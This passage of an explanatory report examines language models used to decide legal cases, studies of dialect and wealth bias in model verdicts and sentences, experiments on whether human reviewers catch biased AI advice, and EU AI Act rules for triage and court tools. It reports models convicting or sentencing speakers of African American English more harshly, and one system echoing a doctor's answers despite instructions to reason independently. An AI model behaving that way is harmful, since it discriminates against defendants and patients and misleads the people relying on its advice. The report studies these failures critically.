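A rule requiring US judges to disclose AI use would need to specify what they must disclose. The losing side would learn almost nothing from a statement that the judge used AI, and might appeal over harmless uses such as checking grammar. Judges could instead give the parties the AI's summary of the evidence to correct, as the AAA does. They could object that they don't share their clerks' memos either, because confidentiality lets them explore ideas freely. That objection is stronger for a list of possible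 questions than for a summary of the evidence, because the parties know the evidence best and could check the summary in an afternoon.

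## Experiments in which a language model decides the legal case

Researchers have tested language models by having them decide legal cases, although most judges who use the models still decide cases themselves. In two experiments, models followed the law more closely than US federal judges did. In others, the model's verdict or sentence changed with the defendant's dialect or wealth, neither of which had any bearing on guilt.

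### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The participants decided a simulated appeal adapted from a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

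Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The defendant's character did influence the judges, and precedent affected them less. Law students who took part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

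The experiment had 31 judges, so each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16. If roughly half the judges in each group uphold the decision, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 35 percentage points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a sizeable effect of precedent on the judges. Running GPT-4o many times doesn't solve the equivalent problem for the model, because a thousand answers still come from one decision-maker working on one case.

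### Which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used newer models and a more technical question. The participants acted as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. Spamann and Daniel Klerman had earlier given this task to federal judges. In one version the court had to choose the law by a fixed rule, and in the other by a more flexible standard.

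A well-known standard of this kind requires judges to decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Spamann and Klerman, in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, describe the worry that such open-ended tests let judges decide in biased ways, for example in favour of the person suing.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version, though some other models did. The judges made errors under both the rule and the standard. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but that difference could be due to chance. Some judges also got the facts wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

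An "error" in this experiment means a departure from the law as it plainly reads. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it grants. That excuse is much weaker for judges who misapplied a fixed rule or misread the facts.

### More lawful, or a worse judge

Formalism means deciding cases strictly by rule and precedent. Legal realists argue that, in practice, judges also respond to fairness and sympathy, and many people think judges should.

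Suppose a tenant has ten days to contest an eviction and files on the eleventh because she was in hospital. A formalist judge rejects the filing, while another judge looks for a way to hear her. Landlords and tenants can rely on a deadline only if courts enforce it, but a court that always enforces it will sometimes evict a person who had a good defence. A model that rejects every late filing has therefore made a value judgement, even if it never mentions one.

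On one reading of the two experiments, the models did better than the judges, because legislatures and higher courts make the law and people with the same case should get the same result. Sympathy also tends to go to people who present themselves well, so a judge who makes exceptions may make them mostly for articulate people.

On the other reading, experienced judges depart from strict rules because they have learned when rules produce injustice. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran also doubt that there are many cases where the rules should be applied strictly and human emotion prevents it.

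The war-crimes experiment shows that sympathy influenced the judges, but it does not show whether they had good reasons for this. Judges normally consider a defendant's character in sentencing, but it is harder to justify using it to uphold or overturn a lower court's decision on a point of law.

Posner suggests that models are formalists because they learn from what he calls the "official story" of law. In published opinions, judges justify their decisions with rules and precedents, and seldom admit that they felt sympathy for someone. A model that learned from these opinions would reproduce only the reasons that judges state.

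### What counts as "no bias"

The war-crimes experiment is like an identity-swap test that varies how sympathetic the defendant seems. If sympathy should not matter, GPT-4o passes and the judges fail. Suppose a group of judges overturns 60% of decisions against sympathetic defendants and 40% against unsympathetic ones. A formalist would count the whole 20-point gap as bias. Someone who wants judges to consider the individual would first ask what made the defendant sympathetic, because genuine remorse might justify a difference but a pleasant face would not. A model with no gap has disregarded remorse as well as appearance.

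A formalist model can also pass an identity-swap test while applying a law that affects groups unequally. Suppose a law imposes a $500 fine, with a week in jail for anyone who does not pay. If a tester changes the defendant from rich to poor, the model gives the same sentence, but the poor defendant goes to jail because they cannot pay the fine. A formalist would blame the law rather than the judge, but a judge concerned with fairness in the particular case might let the poor defendant pay in instalments.

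Similar choices arise in contract disputes, where one school of thought treats a contract as a promise that people ought to keep and another treats it as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model is now itself a legal judgement. If a court switched from a model that leans towards the first view to one that leans towards the second, it would change its approach to contract law without amending any rule.

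### Verdicts that changed with dialect

A model that ignores a defendant's sympathetic story may still be influenced by who the defendant is. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning race. They gave the models tweets in African American English or in standard American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart used "I am".

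In the first of two hypothetical trials, the researchers gave the models only a tweet and the information that its writer was accused of an unspecified crime. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to "convicted" and "acquitted". In the second trial, the writer had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life in prison and death.

| Outcome the model preferred | African American English | Standard American English | Difference |
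|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

Dialect therefore raised convictions by about a tenth and death sentences by about a fifth. These rates combine tests on tweets translated from one dialect to the other with tests on unrelated tweets in each dialect. Differences in topic could have affected the results for the unrelated tweets, but the two kinds of test gave broadly consistent results. In a separate analysis of stereotypes, the researchers also tried Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing could adequately explain the pattern.

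The models also convicted speakers of both dialects without evidence. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a court would have to acquit everyone. The models convicted 62% of the speakers of standard English, so they were not applying the law. Since nothing but prejudice could guide their answers, the experiment is good for detecting prejudice, but it gives a poor estimate of how much dialect would matter in a case with fingerprints and witnesses.

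### Why safer-sounding models still failed

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models associated them only with positive qualities, such as "brilliant". When the same models were asked to describe the writer of a tweet in African American English, their strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy".

The researchers attribute the difference to how developers remove racism from models. One common method is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Raters easily recognise an insult to Black people, but common datasets for this training contain no examples that teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

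A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, supports this account. The researchers scored how favourable each model's strongest associations were on a scale from −2 to 2. The score for direct questions about African Americans rose from 0.2 with GPT-3 to 1.0 with GPT-3.5. The score for African American dialect went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect.

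### Retests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, respond to two signals of race. One experiment changed only the first name in a short text, and the other changed only the dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the writer. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

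| Judgement about the writer | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, though the effect was too small to be significant in any single model. But all 19 rated speakers of African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected name-based discrimination in hiring, which auditors check most often, but not the less visible discrimination based on dialect.

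Some of the dialect gaps are open to dispute, because many employers would also call informal grammar unprofessional, although they may share the same prejudice. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about prison are harder to excuse. It never associated a writer of standard English with prison, but did so for 22% of the same texts in African American English. Maverick was an extreme case, and although nearly all the models leaned the same way on some judgements, they did not on prison.

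In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three models favoured standard English when rating one tweet at a time, mostly by small to moderate margins. The gaps grew when the models rated both versions together. DeepSeek's average gap, measured in standard deviations, rose by 52%.

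This matters for courts because a case file usually contains several people's words. A judge might ask a model which of two witnesses seems more credible, and one of them might speak African American English. Testing the model on each statement separately would then understate the problem. Törnberg's models also received both dialects in the same batch, which may have widened the gaps in the table.

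Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model scored one tweet at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits. When it compared the two versions side by side, the results were mixed, and some gaps grew. Both retests show that the underlying prejudice has persisted in newer models. Neither asked for verdicts or sentences, so they don't show that these models would still convict or condemn more speakers of the dialect.

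### Swapping traits in real criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, came closer to a real court's work. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. Changing 65 such details produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. The researchers left out cases in which the detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then proposed sentences.

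In the main test, with randomness set to its minimum, changing a trait changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. That figure includes noise, so the researchers also compared sentences only between versions of the same case, to check whether each trait consistently shifted them in one direction.

The study made 96 comparisons for each model at a significance threshold of 10%, so an unbiased model would show about 9.6 significant results by chance. If the comparisons were independent, an unbiased model would show 20 or more only about once in a thousand tries. By this kind of calculation, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. However, the comparisons reuse the same cases, so they are not fully independent, and the true odds are less certain than the calculation suggests.

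The defendant's wealth had a significant effect on sentence length in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age had one in only a single model. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences. People registered in rural areas tended to get longer sentences in the models affected by household registration, and earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese courts. The level of the court was also among the traits that led to the most bias. Higher courts handle more serious crimes, so a model may have learned to give longer sentences in higher courts even when the facts of the crime are identical.

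Neither newer nor larger models were significantly less biased, and Chinese and American models did about equally well. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and do not reason before answering, so these null results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The models were also bad at sentencing. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219%. A sentence can be too short by at most 100%, so many of the proposed sentences must have been far too long. Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models were also more biased, probably because a model can match human judges' sentences partly by copying their prejudices.

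### From the experiment to a courtroom

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a better result against the same kind of benchmark. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and the paper presents this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

Scoring a model by how close it comes to the judges' average sentence rewards it for being less erratic than individual judges, but penalises it for avoiding a bias that they share. Suppose three judges would give a burglar 12, 24 and 36 months. Their sentences are on average 8 months away from the mean of 24, so a model that proposes 30 months scores better than they do, because it is only 6 months away. This is an advantage for a defendant who might otherwise draw the harshest judge. But if all three judges add six months for defendants from the countryside, the mean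 for those defendants rises to 30, and a model that proposes 24 months wherever the burglar comes from will seem to be wrong by six months.

The strong results for legal accuracy come from narrow tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used a fixed set of materials to answer a technical question that had a clear answer. No lawyer argued the other side, and no witness changed their testimony. The judges also worked under artificial conditions, and might have taken more care if someone's money or freedom had depended on the answer. The models may also have had an advantage because both original experiments were public before Posner and Saran repeated them, and could have been in the models' training text.

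Results are less clear when models are asked what words mean. The Chicago law school describes a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), a study of this practice, found that changing the format of such a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. It also found that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements.

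Some judges and scholars hope that asking a model will reduce the role of a judge's own preferences. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject this promise of objectivity. If the answer depends on the question's format, a judge who rewords the question until the model agrees has as much discretion as before and can also cite the model's answer as support.

Dialect bias seems less sensitive to wording. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested three versions of its prompt on Llama 3.1 70B and found bias in the same direction each time. A court that averaged a model's answers over many phrasings would therefore get steadier interpretations, but could not expect to remove bias against a defendant's dialect.

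A model's response to sympathy may depend on its role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors with different profiles and gave them emotional statements by defendants. The jurors held on to early impressions, and their decisions followed ideology and affinity with the defendant. The statements could help or harm a defendant's case. The study reduced testimony and cross-examination to a speech by the defendant and used different models and cases from *Judge AI*, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest that indifference to sympathy may not be a fixed property of language models.

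Human judges and jurors also have biases. In research cited by Hofmann and colleagues, listeners judged a man giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he spoke African American English. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that judges may see people without lawyers as less competent. Neither team gave human judges the same altered cases as the models, so their results cannot show whether humans or models would treat a defendant more fairly. Such a comparison is hard to arrange because a judge who has read one version of a case will recognise the next, so researchers need a new judge for nearly every version.

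## Whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

Experiments that compare people's decisions with and without biased AI advice show that people catch some of the bias but miss a good deal of it. This matters because organisations that use AI advice usually point out that a person has the last word. Nurses can override TriageGO, arbitrators can rewrite the AI's draft award, and at Meta people decide appeals over disabled accounts. European law also requires human oversight of some systems.

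### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send police or only medics to men in mental health emergencies. Sending police can put a man at risk if he is not violent, and medics sent alone can be at risk if he is. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

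One group decided without advice. The others got advice from either a fair or a biased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers needed only 2,000 short sentences to train the biased version to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

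The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If participants sent the police to 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 40% of Black men.

| Comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim and other men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
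| Other people, Black and white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Other people, Muslim and other men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Participants who showed no bias without advice therefore became biased by following it, and clinical training did not prevent this. However, the summaries stated race explicitly, which may have made participants more careful. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have shown prejudice even without advice if a name or voice had indicated race instead.

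Clinicians' odds of calling the police nearly tripled when the biased model recommended it, but the model's flags had no detectable effect. A recommendation tells participants whether to call the police, so they can accept it without further thought. A flag gives them one consideration, and they must still decide whether it justifies the call.

Clinicians did respond to the fair model's flags, perhaps because the biased model raised flags too often to be believable. The other participants hardly responded to flags from either model. For them, flags prevented harm mainly because they had little influence, so good advice given as flags would also be less useful. The benefit of flags is also clearer for religion than for race. For race, the difference between the two formats could be due to chance when each group of participants is analysed separately.

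### Explanations of a biased diagnosis

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice a model's bad reasons when they can see why it reached its conclusion. In their 2023 study, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI and then six with it, including three with deliberately biased predictions, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

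Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the model. Clinicians on their own were correct about 73% of the time. Predictions from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps reduced this loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age unrelated to pneumonia, yet clinicians accepted the diagnosis.

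On these figures, advice without heatmaps would leave average accuracy unchanged if about one prediction in five were biased, since 0.2 × 11.3 roughly equals 0.8 × 2.9. If bias were rarer, a hospital's average accuracy would rise. But if the model were biased only about patients over 80, the entire loss in accuracy would fall on those patients, and the average would not show this.

### Advice from language models

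Both experiments used older models, but newer trials with language models have found similar weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about twice as large.

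Experience reduces the effect of wrong recommendations on reviewers but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

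Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes doctors change their minds. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

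The next table covers the cases in which either the doctor or the model was right at first, but not both.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

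Citations seem to persuade doctors whether or not the answer is correct. But the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources more generously. The row on wrong advice is also based on only 48 decisions.

These trials planted or observed errors that had nothing to do with a patient's race or sex. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) varied both. Fifty US doctors watched either a white male actor or a Black female actor describe chest pain, and answered four questions before and after help from GPT-4. The doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Only 12% of the doctors had initially chosen the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with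 a full dose of aspirin.

The doctors accepted useful advice about equally for both patients, which is good news for hospitals. However, on the triage and risk questions, every doctor saw the same prepared answers for either patient, so the trial tested whether doctors apply fair advice equally, not whether they notice biased advice. The trial also used only one case. The 16-point gap between the two patients barely changed.

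### Reviewers who knew about the bias

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers that a system discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real applicants for a small job or loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI, while others received grades from a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

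The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. Yet they often went against the advice, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias, if their rejections don't target the biased part.

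Interviews with 13 participants suggest this was partly because they saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The fair system did not eliminate discrimination by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

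### A bail judge with and without a score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of algorithmic advice on a judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The judge received the person's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation derived from them in a random half of 1,891 cases, and neither in the other half.

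The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. The judge set it in 25.2% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 25.6% with it. Seeing the recommendation slightly increased how often the judge agreed with it, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%.

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with missing evidence. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a signature. But random assignment means that both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released that way. Call this unknown share S. It consists of people the judge rightly releases (R) and people who get needless cash bail (N), so

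S = R + N

Because S is the same in both halves,

N with advice − N without advice = R without advice − R with advice

Suppose each half had 1,000 people, and the judge released 620 who stayed out of trouble when deciding alone, but only 600 when given the advice. The advice would have led to 20 more needless demands for cash bail, even though nobody knows the total number of needless demands. The researchers could measure the difference in missed offences directly by counting the released people who got into trouble.

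By these measures, the advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes, either overall or for white and non-white defendants separately. The figures come from interim data from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. But they are consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

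Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. They could calculate only a range, because some people whom the PSA would have released had to post cash bail. Decisions by the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions, especially for non-white defendants.

Whether that makes the PSA worse than the judge depends on how much weight each error gets. For violent crime, the evidence favours the judge even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. For missed hearings, it favours the judge only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. The evidence does not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

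The researchers then gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Their prompt called for release if the risk of unnecessary jailing was "too high", and for cash bail if the risk of missed hearings or crime was "too high". It did not define "too high", so the model had to decide how to weigh the risks. The model was harsher than the judge, imposing more needless cash bail in every group without significantly reducing missed offences. A current model might predict better, but the same prompt would still leave it to decide how to weigh the risks.

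### Unequal overrides in Kentucky

Dane County's judge rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations that came with the PSA scores. Judges in Kentucky often rejected lenient recommendations too. From June 2011, the state recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate in this group by 37 percentage points. It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

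In a 2019 study, economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black (The Intercept, 2020). Megan Stevenson, another researcher, told The Intercept that judges had read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. An identity-swap test of the score would not have revealed this difference, because it arose only when judges used the score.

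Albright later examined why recommendations change decisions. Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, so the 2011 recommendations gave judges little new information, according to the Minneapolis Fed. If judges cared only about information, their bail decisions should have stayed the same. But a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime faces public blame, and can deflect some of it if they followed official advice. On this theory, lenient recommendations should produce more lenient decisions, and the Minneapolis Fed reports that the recommendations did change how judges set bail.

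This is another reason orders and flags can have different effects. A flag gives a decision-maker less protection from blame than an order does. A hospital that investigated nurses only when they overrode its triage tool would create the same incentive to comply, even if it often reminded them to use their own judgement.

Removing reviewers' power to override recommendations would not necessarily make outcomes fairer. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But when Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the state's sentencing recommendations, racial disparities rose slightly, if they changed at all. The largest change was that defendants under 23 were imprisoned more relative to older ones. Age predicts reoffending, but many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy, a value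 judgement they could not have acted on under full compliance.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide first should keep the AI's answer from shaping their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis, with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

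The AI was usually right in this trial, so its influence mostly helped. The researchers planted no biased advice, so the result doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. Deciding first doesn't always protect a correct answer either. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and some still abandoned correct ones.

When doctors answered first, their answers also influenced the model. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Despite instructions to analyze the case independently, the system included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in its suggestions in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% in the group where the AI answered first. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's.

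The main advantage of deciding before seeing the AI's advice may be the record it leaves. A hospital can see which decisions changed after the advice, in which direction, and for which patients. It could then check whether an AI tool lowers women's urgency ratings more often than men's, which it cannot tell from the final ratings alone. Deciding first may also take longer, which matters more to a triage nurse with a full waiting room than to a judge. An average case took 57 seconds longer in the group that answered first, though this difference could be due to chance.

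### Warnings on doubtful advice

Designers can also vary how strongly they present each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

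Such a warning works only if the models that produce it do not share the error. They plausibly would not share a planted misdiagnosis, but they are more likely to share a prejudice. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, so a panel drawn from them might well give no warning about a biased judgement.

### Checking a random sample

None of these experiments tested content moderators, who can correct only the decisions that reach them. Meta has fewer reviewers than before, so people review fewer posts. Moderators who see only flagged posts and appeals can reverse wrongful removals but will not find violations that the system missed. Similarly, a judge who reads only the documents that an AI tool selected will not see relevant ones that it left out.

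Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes and reviewing overrides for bias, though they did not test either measure. A random sample of all cases, including those where the AI suggested no action, would show both kinds of error, but finding rare errors requires a large sample. In the first section's example, 1,000 of the 971,200 posts that the classifier did not flag were violations, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one. Auditors could sample more posts with scores just below the threshold and adjust their estimates for the oversampling.

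Comparing groups also takes many cases. If reviewers override the AI for 10% of white patients and 15% of Black patients, an audit needs roughly 690 patients from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large hospital could collect that many cases in weeks, but a small court might need years. The auditors should also judge each case before they see the AI's recommendation, because it could sway them as it may have swayed the original reviewers.

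## European rules for moderation, triage and courts

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies many systems for emergency triage and courts as high-risk, so their developers will have to examine them for bias before selling them. Content moderation falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rather than these high-risk rules. The DSA gives users rights after a platform has acted on a post and makes platforms publish data about their errors. It already applies in full, while the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

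### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar systems in arbitration when the outcome binds the parties, so a European version of the AI arbitrator would be high-risk. Tools for the parties' lawyers are not on the list.

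A system on the high-risk list stays there even if humans are involved in the decision, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose. A triage tool whose advice nurses can overrule is therefore high-risk, just like one that decides alone.

A second route covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. A tool like TriageGO, which uses vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care, would probably fall under this route. The Commission's examples for Annex III are tools that prioritise emergency patients without any clinical assessment or diagnosis.

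### What the high-risk duties require

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. For example, a company that sells a language model for sorting emergency patients into five levels of urgency must identify how wrong ratings could harm patients, and reduce those risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". It must examine the model's training and test data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also design the system to keep logs, and state in the instructions how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

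The company must also design the system so that a nurse can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the recruiters and bankers in the previous section adopted a system's bias despite a warning.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to a summary by Access Now, a digital rights organisation, deployers must use the system correctly, ensure human oversight, monitor the system and, in some cases, be transparent with the people affected.

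### Testing the exemption on a case summary

A provider can exempt a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people (uses personal data to evaluate them) never qualifies for this exemption. The table shows how the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of draft examples, classifies tools for judges.

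| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Builds a chronology or finds passages in the evidence | Not on the list |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | On the list but exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it does not address | On the list but exempt |
| Summarises or selects key arguments from a hearing transcript | Possibly high-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
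| Drafts the decision or its reasons | High-risk |

Suppose a European court buys a tool for files like the 2,000 pages in the warehouse manager's case. If the tool only finds every mention of his age, it is a search tool and is not on the list. If it marks the "fresh energy" remark as important, it does not qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tools, because the Commission's draft excludes tools that make a "value judgement", such as labelling material useful or less useful.

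A plain summary is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, as long as the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, a court tool might be exempt if the judge still read the evidence. But a two-page summary of 2,000 pages has to leave almost everything out, and choosing what to leave out means judging what is useful. A judge who reads the whole file anyway saves little time. The exemption therefore fits summaries of short reports much better than those of long case files.

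The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the full assessment. The database entry must state which of the four exemptions the provider relies on. A 2026 amendment removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so a party to a case could not see there why the provider thinks the exemption applies.

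A judge could also paste the file into a general chatbot. A system's risk classification depends on the purpose its provider gives it, so the judge might get the same summary from a system that is not high-risk. An organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether one judge's use of a chatbot would have that effect.

### Where a consumer health chatbot falls

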